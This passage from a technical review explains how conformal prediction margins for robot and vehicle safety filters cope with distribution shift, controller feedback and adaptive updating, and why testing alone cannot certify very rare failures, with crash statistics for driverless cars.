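The main objection to all these allowances is that calibration data can't reveal ρ. The data come from the old building and would look the same whether the new one was nearly identical or completely different. Long and colleagues acknowledge that all their shift-aware methods need the size of the shift as an input, and write, "None is assumption-free." Their 8 m allowance shows how easily that input can be wrong, even when researchers have data from both conditions.

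Defenders reply that an ordinary margin also assumes a value for ρ, which is zero. Writing down a larger value at least lets other people question it. Zhao et al. and Rahaman et al. both compare ρ to the uncertainty limits in robust control, where engineers have long designed for a stated range of model errors without knowing the true error. Both groups treat ρ as a setting that engineers can raise for more protection.

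The reply is convincing about openness, but it doesn't justify the value of ρ. If engineers lower ρ until the robot fits through the aisles, the guarantee depends on a number they chose for convenience.

Engineers can avoid some of this by fixing the margin first, then calculating the largest shift it can absorb. For ε = 5%, a warehouse margin of 0.37 m tolerates a total variation of 4%, or a uniform growth in errors of 13 cm. A limit in physical units is often more useful to the people approving it, because a safety inspector can compare 13 cm with the error a worn sensor or a faster walking pace would add. A total variation of 4% is much harder to judge.

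## What happens when the margin changes how the controller behaves?

A margin can shift the distribution of errors even if the building and the workers stay the same, because it changes how the robot brakes and which routes it takes. If the engineers record the new errors and recalculate the margin, they change the robot's behaviour again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied this circular dependence in controllers with a safety filter. In one of their examples, adding a correctly calculated margin causes a controller that never failed before to fail every time.

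### A safety filter with room for model error

A control barrier function is a barrier certificate that helps to choose the controller's actions. As before, h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. At every moment the ordinary controller proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies

predicted rate of change of h ≥ −γh + r × (slope of h).

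The constant γ sets how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. A model of the machine predicts its motion, and the margin r is the largest error in that prediction that the filter allows for. Multiplying r by the slope of h converts this error bound into a change in h. If a run starts in the safe region and the model error never exceeds r, h never becomes negative.

In the earlier example of a warehouse robot driving towards a person, γ was 1 per second, and the robot could approach at up to 1 m/s when it was 1.5 m away. With r = 0.2 m/s, the filter allows only 0.8 m/s at that distance and commands a stop at 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m. The robot can then move up to 0.2 m/s faster than commanded without coming closer than 0.5 m.

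Hsu and Tsukamoto proposed in 2025 that r be chosen from data by recording the largest model error in each run and taking the error at the conformal rank. The guarantee requires the recorded runs to come from the controller that uses the resulting margin, but nobody can run that controller before calculating the margin.

### A margin that makes every run fail

The counterexample has a single state x, and safety means x ≥ 0, so h = x. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the action, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u. A positive action therefore lowers x, although the model predicts that it raises x. The size of the model error is (2 + x)|u|.

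Each run starts at a random x between 0 and 1 and lasts two time units. The tolerated failure probability ε is 10%, and γ is 0.5.

1. The original controller always applies u = −0.3. In reality x then rises at the rate 0.3(1 + x), so every run is safe.
2. The model error, 0.3(2 + x), rises with x. Its largest value in a run is between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the start. The 90th percentile is 0.3 × (1 + 1.9e^0.6), or 1.34, and this becomes the margin r.
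3. The filter now requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The proposed action of −0.3 never satisfies this for x between 0 and 1, so the filter applies 1.34 − 0.5x instead, which is at least 0.84.
4. The model predicts that this action moves x away from the limit. In reality x falls at a rate of at least 1.34. A run that starts at x = 1 drops below zero after 0.63 time units, and all other runs do so sooner.

| | Original controller | Controller with the margin |
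|---|---|---|
| Action u | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Largest model error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | at least 2.5 |
| Runs that stay safe | all | none |

More calibration runs would not help, since 1.34 is the exact percentile for the original controller. A larger margin makes things worse because the filter pushes harder in the wrong direction. Doubling r to 2.68 shortens the longest safe period from 0.63 to 0.28 time units. With r = 0, every run would stay safe, because the filter would only weaken the original action near x = 0, and x would rise more slowly. Any positive margin r is too small at x = 0, because the filter applies u = r there, which produces a model error of 2r.

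The example is possible but not typical, because few engineers would deploy a model that predicts the wrong direction. The circle usually does less damage with better models, but it can still make the stated guarantee false.

### Adding an allowance for the new controller

The repair uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an opponent may alter by a limited amount. Here, the change of controller alters the data. Suppose that switching to the new controller raises a run's largest model error by at most M from any given start. If 90% of runs with the old controller have errors of at most q, then at least 90% of runs with the new one have errors of at most q + M. The new margin must therefore be at least q + M.

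M depends on the new margin, which the engineers have not chosen yet. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by limiting how much the error can change per unit change in the margin. If this sensitivity is at most κ, the condition becomes

r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

For κ below 1, the smallest margin that satisfies it is

- (q − κr_old)/(1 − κ) if q is at least r_old,
- (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ) if q is below r_old.

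Suppose the old margin is 0.8, the runs made with it give q = 1.0, and κ = 0.2. The new margin is (1.0 − 0.16)/0.8 = 1.05. The margin has grown by 0.25, so errors may grow by up to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the new margin covers this because 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.05. If q had been 0.6, the margin would have fallen to 0.63.

The engineers then run the new controller, record its errors and repeat the calculation. Larger changes to the margin need larger allowances, so the margin falls in small steps. When the margin has to rise, a higher sensitivity κ requires a larger increase. With κ = 0.8, the first example would give a new margin of 1.8. If κ is 1 or more, no increase can cover the extra error it may cause. In the counterexample, κ is at least 2 because raising the margin by 0.1 raises u by 0.1 and the model error by at least 0.2.

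Engineers could instead freeze the new controller and test it on new runs, as they would after any other change. The allowance is useful when those runs would be dangerous, because it provides a guarantee before the new controller's first run. That guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ for each update separately, so the chance that at least one margin is too small grows with the number of updates.

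### Does the margin settle down?

Ideally, the updates lead to a margin that equals the 90th percentile of the errors made by the controller that uses it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance to this margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.2 this factor is 0.5, so the distance at least halves. The factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. For larger κ, the margin may still settle, but the proof does not show that it will. The guarantee for each update holds whether or not the margin converges.

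It does depend on κ being a true upper limit, and this is the method's main weakness. A small change in an early action puts the system in a slightly different state, where the controller acts differently again, so two runs can drift further and further apart. The general formula for κ therefore contains the factor

(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ,

where T is the length of a run and Λ limits how fast two runs can separate. For Λ = 1 per second, the factor is 6.4 for a two-second run, 147 for five seconds and about 163,000 for twelve. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be conservative for long runs and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, with its own chance of error added to δ. Such an estimate can miss a few states where a small change in the margin has a large effect.

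### Three simulated tests

The researchers compared their method with three others: no margin, a margin calibrated once, and a margin recalculated after every round with no allowance.

In the first test, a controller had to balance a pendulum, and the filter enforced stability instead of safety. It used a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the upright position and has to keep shrinking. Each of ten rounds used 200 calibration runs. All three methods with a margin ended with one of about 0.53 and stabilised every test run, compared with 36% of runs without a margin. The margin hardly changed the errors, so calibrating it once was enough.

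In the second test, a simulated vehicle crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. Its model was least accurate near the obstacles, and a larger margin changed how the vehicle passed them. The table gives the results after 20 rounds. The target was 90% of runs within the margin.

| Method | Margin | Runs within the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
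| Recalculated, no allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalculated with allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margin the researchers calibrated only once missed its target by 23 percentage points, but no run ended in a collision, because an error above the margin doesn't always cause one. The method with the allowance was stricter than necessary. With 200 runs, its Hoeffding correction selects the 198th smallest error, while the exact binomial version would select the 188th.

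In the third test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly between large columns, and a larger margin increased the errors. The quadcopter repeatedly braked in front of areas the margin closed off, and its model is least accurate during sharp braking. Calibrating once gave a margin of 0.67, at which the quadcopter entered the course and got stuck. With repeated updates, the margin settled at a value that let the quadcopter fly through and keep its distance from the columns.

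The tests used κ values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the maze, at 0.3, satisfied the convergence condition. But a rough calculation from the published settings puts the general formula's κ for the maze above 100, because each run lasts 12 time units, so 0.3 can't be the worst-case limit given by that formula. The maze results are consistent with a κ of 0.3 but do not prove it.

### People who react to the robot

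A margin can also change how people behave. If the warehouse robot starts giving workers more room, they may step in front of it more readily, and the network that predicts their movements then makes new errors.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of repair to a car planning its route around a pedestrian. The car starts with a margin large enough to be safe for any permitted plan, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path. If the pedestrian stays closer to the path than that, the car reduces the margin in steps, each time allowing for how the pedestrian might respond to the new plan.

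This allowance requires a limit on how strongly the pedestrian's movement can depend on the car's, which is harder to justify for people than for machines. If a pedestrian crosses only when the car is slower than some speed, a tiny change in the car's speed near that threshold can completely change the pedestrian's path, so no finite limit holds.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) presents a method that can be run without knowing this limit, but its guarantee is weaker. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross a circular area, predict each other's paths with neural networks and replan continually. The method starts without a margin, records 250 encounters, calculates a margin for each step of the prediction and moves the current margin most of the way towards it. It repeats this until the margins barely change. Binny and Dixit prove that the margins converge if each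 change in them affects the vehicles' behaviour so little that the next change is smaller. The safety guarantee applies only once the margins have converged.

In the tests with two vehicles, only one used a margin, and up to 15% of prediction errors could exceed it. With three vehicles, all of them used margins, and the limit was 10%. A run counted as successful when the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

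| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Errors above the margin | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
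| 3 | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once gave margins that were far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so engineers can't assume that the error always goes in one direction. The large two-vehicle margins caused deadlocks in which neither vehicle could proceed. The collision rates of the three methods with margins are too close to rank, because a single run changes the rate by 0.5 percentage points in the 200 two-vehicle test runs.

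With three vehicles, the repeated method without retraining slightly exceeded its 10% limit. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, the margins began to change again. A pause in the updates is therefore weak evidence that the margins have settled.

### Teams that share their margins

When several robots work together, changing one robot's margin can alter the errors of all the others. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the repair to teams with different classes of robot, such as drones and ground vehicles, with a separate margin for each class.

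Robots on the same mission affect each other, so their errors aren't independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore reduce each mission to one score per class. If four of five robots must stay within their margin, they take each robot's largest error and use the fourth smallest of the five as the score. A hundred missions with five robots each give 100 calibration scores for that class, not 500. The new margin for each class must cover the ranked score plus an allowance for the changes in all the margins together.

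In Cherenson and Panagou's first simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load, and the margins covered errors in lifting force. From the system's equations, they derived sensitivity limits of 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones. The sensitivity measured between pairs of simulated missions that differed only in their margins never exceeded these limits. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin was 0.16 newtons for the light drones and 1.48 newtons for the heavy ones. These margins covered 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, respectively, against a target of 90%.

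Two other simulations used much higher sensitivities. In one, teams of three ground vehicles and three drones moved in formation around obstacles, with sensitivities of 9.4 and 10.3. In the other, teams of ten robots tracked a moving target, with sensitivities of 1.6 and 11.6. When the sensitivity is above 1, the method can lower a margin but never raise it. For a single class with κ = 10.3, each update closes only about 9% of the gap between the current margin and the ranked score.

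If that score is above the current margin, no new margin satisfies the condition, and the team returns to a conservative starting margin. The team has to know that the starting margin is safe, and can check this with an ordinary counting test because they set the margin before the runs.

In both simulations, coverage stayed above 90% for both classes over ten updates while the margins shrank. When Cherenson and Panagou left out the allowance, coverage in the formation test fell below the target and fewer robots avoided collisions. When they updated each robot separately, coverage for the drones also fell below the target after the fifth update, because this version didn't account for changes in the other robots' margins.

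### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

All these repairs need a limit on how strongly errors respond to a new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by using how often each policy would choose each action, which engineers know exactly. The method starts with a trusted policy and its recorded results, and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action than the trusted policy does.

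Suppose the trusted warehouse policy takes a short cut in 10% of runs and a detour in the other 90%. Runs that take the short cut fail 4% of the time and runs that take the detour fail 0.5% of the time, so the policy fails in 0.85% of runs. A new policy, trained for speed, would take the short cut in 80% of runs. Engineers can estimate its failure rate from the old data by counting each short-cut run eight times and each detour run 0.22 times, which gives 3.3%. If the operator tolerates a failure rate of 2%, the engineers can limit the ratio of new to old route frequencies to four. The robot then takes the short cut in at most 40% of runs and fails in at most 1.9% of runs.

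With real data these rates are estimates, and the boldest policy that appears safe may appear so only by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore start near the trusted policy and raise the limit on the ratio only as long as every policy along the way passes a check using a cautiously adjusted estimate. Earlier conformal methods for controlling average losses assumed that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. That assumption can fail when the setting changes the policy, so the new proof instead requires that small changes in the setting or the data have small effects. The guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration data.

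During deployment, the system draws actions at random and rejects some of them so that the rest stay within the limit. This takes extra computation but no retraining, even when an operator changes the tolerated risk. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, on choosing which data to label and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer evaluations on designs that nobody could make.

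None of these tasks involves a robot, and the method has limits that matter for robots. If the trusted policy never took the short cut, its data contain no evidence about the short cut and the ratio is infinite. A controller that always gives the same action for the same observation has no useful ratios either, unless engineers add some randomness. Ratios also multiply over a run, so if a policy makes ten choices that are each 1.5 times as likely as before, the whole run is about 58 times as likely. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same, which rules out cases where workers change their habits in response to the robot's new behavior.

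## How can the size of the shift be estimated or tracked?

Engineers can't tell from test runs in the old building how different the new one is, so they need other evidence to estimate the shift radius ρ rather than guess it. Four kinds of method provide this evidence.

| Method | Extra data needed | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a simulator | Real runs in the new building, each repeated in simulation | The average score there, with confidence 1 − δ |
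| Reweight the old runs | How common each situation is in the new building | The usual average coverage, if the weights are right |
| Predict the shift | Past runs under many conditions, and a reading of the current ones | Coverage of a whole run, if the predicted radius is large enough |
| Adjust during operation | The error after each decision | The long-run share of misses |

### Checking a simulator against real runs

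Suppose the engineers record 10,000 situations in the new building and simulate the robot in all of them. It fails in 1% of the simulated runs. They then pick 200 of the situations at random and run the real robot in those. If it fails in 3% of the real runs and in 1.5% of their simulated counterparts, the simulator is 1.5 percentage points too optimistic, and the corrected failure rate is 2.5%. In general, the estimate is

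average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Prediction-powered inference uses paired simulated and real runs to correct the simulator's bias, however large it is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* adds a confidence interval that holds for the actual number of runs.

In its first experiment, a robot arm trained only to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The researchers tested 60 objects in both reality and simulation, with five real runs per object, and up to 700 more objects in simulation only. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. With π0, a general-purpose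 robot controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers kept only π0's three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

More simulation makes the average simulated score more precise, but not the average difference between paired real and simulated scores. The precision of that average difference depends on the number of real runs and on how much the difference varies from pair to pair. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the differences vary less than the real scores only when the correlation between real and simulated scores is above 0.5.

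That condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. If the warehouse robot fails in 1% of runs both in reality and in simulation, the simulator has to reproduce more than half of the real failures in the same situations. If the simulated failures occur at the right rate but in different situations, using the simulator makes the estimate less precise than using real runs alone.

The theorem also assumes that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra objects came from an existing library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones. The result is an average score for the sampled building, but a margin requires a bound on the shift in the whole distribution of errors, which the result doesn't provide.

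### Reweighting the old runs

Engineers may be able to count the situations in the new building before they let the robot drive there, for example from security cameras. Weighted conformal prediction, in a form that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such counts to calculate a margin from the old errors:

1. Give each calibration run a weight equal to the likelihood ratio of its situation (deployment relative to testing). Give the new run a weight in the same way.
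2. Divide each weight by the total, including the new run's.
3. Set the margin at the smallest recorded error for which the runs with errors up to that size hold at least 1 − ε of the weight.

The new run's error is unknown, so its weight counts as an infinite error. With equal weights, the method gives the ordinary conformal rank.

Suppose again that crowded aisles rise from 50% to 60% of runs. Each crowded run then has a weight of 1.2, and every other run has a weight of 0.8. Take 100 calibration runs, half of them crowded, with ε = 5% and a new run in a crowded aisle. If the largest errors all came from crowded aisles, the weights move the margin from the fifth-largest error to the fourth-largest.

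Large ratios sharply reduce the effective number of test runs. If a situation came up in only one of the 100 test runs but makes up half of deployment, that run has a weight of 50. A new run in the same situation also has a weight of 50, which is a third of the total weight, so the margin is infinite for any ε below a third. An infinite margin is correct here because a single test run is very little evidence about half of the robot's work.

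The guarantee holds only if the ratios are correct and the errors within each situation stay as they were. If people in crowded aisles walk differently in the new building, no weighting of the old runs can correct for it. The ratios are easy to estimate for two kinds of aisle but hard for camera images. If the estimated ratios describe a distribution within a total variation distance t of the real one, coverage falls by at most t. The engineers then have to bound t instead of ρ, which helps only if t is much smaller than ρ.

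Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, do without the likelihood ratio. Their planner uses a learned model of a machine's motion, and they weight each calibration point by

a^(distance from the planned state and action),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. Points close to the plan count most, because the researchers assume that the model's error changes gradually. Coverage is then at least 1 − ε minus a gap, which depends on how different the errors at the calibration points are from those at the planned state. Nobody knows this gap. The researchers bound it by assuming a maximum rate at which the error distribution can change with distance, which is as hard to establish as the Lipschitz constant of a barrier certificate.

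Lowering a reduces the gap but also reduces the combined weight of the calibration points. The planner plans 15 steps ahead with a risk limit of 0.67% per step, so the margin is finite only if that combined weight is at least 149, where a point exactly at the planned state has a weight of 1.

The planner uses these margins in a method called system level synthesis, which chooses a path together with the corrections the controller will make along it. The planner calculates how far model errors could push the machine off the path despite these corrections, and keeps the tube of possible deviations around the path clear of obstacles. The tube widens where the model is less reliable.

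In one simulated test, a car had to cross a region missing from its training data, where it steered differently. A planner without margins failed in two of ten runs, a planner whose margins had the same shape everywhere failed in one, and the full method failed in none. With a simulated quadcopter, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the planner without margins in four. Ten runs are too few to rank the car planners, and the quadcopter result is only suggestive.

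Another car test is more informative about the guarantee. The margin mattered most when the car entered unfamiliar territory, but the car's first errors there fell outside it. Coverage recovered only as the car added its new errors to the calibration data.

### Predicting the shift from current conditions

The generative model that Rahaman and colleagues trained produces calibration errors to match the traffic a car observes. With such a model, ρ no longer has to cover the whole difference between the old environment and the new one, only the difference between generated and real errors. They describe three ways to estimate it:

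- If a few real runs under the current conditions are available, compare their errors with the generated ones.
- If there are held-out errors from those conditions, measure how accurately the generator predicts the noise it has to remove from them. A theorem converts this accuracy into an upper limit on the 2-Wasserstein distance.
- If there are no data for the current conditions, pool data from the most similar known conditions and apply one of the other two methods.

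The researchers trained the generator on five of their ten simulated environments. They identified the current environment by how fast the other vehicles moved sideways during a short initial period. The generated errors were closest to the real ones when the generator received the correct speed. Radii from either of the first two methods were enough to produce the on-target coverage described earlier.

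The test conditions were favourable because the environments formed a single sequence and most of the unseen ones lay between two the generator had learned from. A new warehouse can differ in ways that the chosen measurement doesn't capture. For instance, a dusty floor lengthens braking distance without changing how fast people walk.

The theorem is also weaker than the margin requires. It limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared movements, so a few errors can move much further than the limit. In the tests, Rahaman and colleagues used this limit as an ∞-Wasserstein radius, which is supposed to cover the largest movement. The good coverage in those tests therefore supports the radius better than the theorem does.

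Generating samples can also make planning too slow. Planning took about 0.04 seconds per step without the generator but up to 0.5 seconds with 500 to 1,000 generated samples, which is longer than the simulated car's time step of 0.125 seconds.

### Adjusting the margin after every decision

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no estimate of the shift. It works the same way whether the new building or the margin itself changed the errors. The robot keeps a working risk level ε_t and sets its margin at the (1 − ε_t) quantile of past errors. After each decision, it observes the actual error and updates the level:

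ε_(t+1) = ε_t + λ(ε − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, ε is the target miss rate, and λ sets the step size. With ε = 10% and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the margin. A success raises it by 0.5 points, which narrows the margin, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions,

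number of misses = εT + (ε_1 − ε_(T+1))/λ.

If the level falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite, so the next error can't exceed it and the level rises. The level can therefore never fall below −λ, and the number of misses can never exceed εT by more than 1 + ε_1/λ. If the robot starts at ε_1 = 10%, it can have at most three extra misses, or 103 in 1,000 decisions. With λ = 0.005, the margin changes more smoothly, but the bound rises to 21 extra misses.

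This argument makes no assumption about the source of the errors, so it holds under any shift. But it controls only the total number of misses. Suppose the robot meets a person at every tenth decision, and its prediction error exceeds the margin each time. The nine easy decisions raise the level by as much as the miss lowers it, so the miss rate stays at the 10% target even though the margin fails at every encounter with a person.

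*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the update to decide when a learned safe policy should take over from the ordinary controller. A neural network predicts how safe the next state will be if the ordinary controller acts. When the next camera image arrives, the filter revises that value and records how much too high the prediction was. The margin is a quantile of these overestimates. If the predicted value minus the margin is too low, the safe policy takes over.

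They trained the network on a simulated car with constant speed and exact steering, then added random disturbances. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in a run of about 600 steps, for a target miss rate of 20%.

| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
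| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Little of this improvement comes from the formal guarantee. Without any filter, the car was unsafe in about 3% of steps, so it would have met a 20% limit anyway. The adaptive filter did better because it was more cautious, using the safe policy for 22 to 26 steps per run instead of 10 to 18.

In a harder task with movable obstacles, 140 of every 1,000 steps were unsafe with the fixed filter, compared with 36 for the adaptive filter at a 20% target and 20 at a 10% target. Both filters cut the number of goals reached from about six per run to about one.

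In these results, a state counts as "unsafe" when the network gives it a low value, and the guarantee concerns the same learned values. If those values are wrong about an obstacle both before and after the car moves, the filter records no miss. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and don't certify the safe policy either.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines the update with a model that adapts to the robot's current condition. Mass, friction, gravity and other properties change from run to run, and the robot can't observe them. The model describes the robot's motion as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and recalculates the weights from recent movements. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield predicts the results of several candidate actions, subtracts an adaptive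 margin from each safety score, and picks at random among the best actions that still score above zero.

Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

m + u(1 − m),

where m is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and u allows for steps at which no safe action is available. If m is 2% and u is 5%, the limit is 6.9%. But the theorem puts no limit on u, and if no candidate passes, the shield takes the one with the best score even though it may be unsafe.

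Kwon and colleagues tested the shield, combined with a safety penalty during training, on eight simulated tasks with more obstacles and with hidden properties outside the training range. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden values. The full check ran in 7% to 29% of steps and lengthened runs by 5% to 45%.

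### Surviving the misses

An adaptive margin widens only after a miss, which is too late if the miss injures someone. With the settings above, the warehouse robot could miss three times in a row before its margin became infinite. Huriot and colleagues describe early violations as feedback that makes their filter more cautious, which is acceptable in a simulator because a car can restart after hitting an obstacle.

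Many misses are harmless, such as a wrong prediction about someone five metres away, and a robot can learn from them. But errors at a distance may differ from errors at close range, and a robot that meets its first patch of oil on the floor has no earlier misses to learn from. The standard update also makes the same adjustment after a miss of 1 cm as after a miss of 1 m. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) brings costs into the calibration, but it also relies on past errors.

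The usual reply is to add a fallback controller that engineers have verified separately. A learned controller normally runs the machine, and a simple verified one takes over when the machine nears the edge of its safe region. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, traces this "Simplex" design to a 2001 paper by Sha. With the fallback in place, a miss causes a delay instead of harm. Neither of the two adaptive filters has such a fallback, since one switches to an unverified learned policy and the other to the least bad action it can find.

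The controller has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still work. In the earlier braking example, the warehouse robot drives at 1 m/s and has to start braking 1 m from a person. If braking is its fallback and it checks its distance only every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch at 1.1 m, or at about 1.23 m on the dusty floor.

So a fallback still depends on a limit on the shift, but the limit now concerns braking and sensing. Engineers can measure braking and sensing on the new floor before anyone walks there, which they can't do with people's movements.

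*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) makes this timing a formal requirement. Before deployment, engineers must check that every state where the switch can occur lies inside the fallback's safe region. The proof assumes the switch takes no time. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies the recovery mode instead of the ordinary controller and looks for the best moment to switch while recovery is still certified.

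A fallback can also take over too early. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, simulated a spacecraft whose learned controller adapts to faulty actuators, the devices that turn and move the craft. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect. But adapting takes time, so a shield that locks the craft into a safe holding mode at the first sign of trouble can stop a recovery that would have succeeded.

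Shojaei sets a recovery deadline using split conformal prediction. With 100 successful recoveries and ε = 5%, the deadline would be the 96th shortest recovery time, so on average at most 5% of successful recoveries would take longer and trigger the shield unnecessarily. A craft that never recovers always misses the deadline, and the shield then takes over. In the simulations, the learned controller stayed in control 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught failed recoveries.

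The deadline limits unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't show that the craft can survive until then. Engineers therefore have to verify separately that the shield still works from any state the craft could reach by the deadline. The deadline is also less reliable for unfamiliar faults. A retrained controller recovered from faults outside its training range only 57–67% of the time, and four times as much data from inside the range made it perform worse. If recoveries from such faults take longer, the shield will interrupt more of them, but the craft stays safe as long as the shield's verification covers those faults.

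## Can testing certify that failures are very rare?

A fallback controller is often the last protection against an injury, so engineers may want it to fail in at most one run in a million. By the zero-failure rule, certifying that at 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. A warehouse robot that makes 200 runs a day would need 41 years. A fleet of 100 identical robots would need five months, but they would be working among people before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

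### Billions of hours and millions of miles

Engineers first met this problem in aircraft software, where a common requirement is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate. It would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't help, because the combined failure rate depends on how often the programs fail together, and those joint failures are also too rare to measure.

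Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking how much a record without failures should change an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate. Suppose the assessor at first considers every failure rate equally likely, and a program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Strigini summarised the argument in a mailing-list exchange that Chambers quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). For a limit of one accident in a billion hours, operating the system before certification added almost nothing to what engineers could already claim.

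In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the arithmetic to cars. US traffic kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so showing that the car does no worse on injuries would take only a few million miles without one. Ladkin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) notes that this repeats the conclusion of the two 1993 papers, which Kalra and Paddock don't mention.

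Another participant in the mailing-list exchange called the 400-year figure "silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release in large numbers. Data from a large fleet would be available only after that release.

### What robotaxis have shown so far

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, reported in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

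The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Companies had to report even scratches, while human drivers often leave real crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, all on ordinary streets.

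| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Austin's two crashes are compatible with a Waymo rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes more from the human drivers than from Waymo. Waymo's rate was 1.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the human rate in San Francisco was about half the rate in Phoenix.

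Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The published rates imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the human rate is known exactly, these counts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% fewer crashes.

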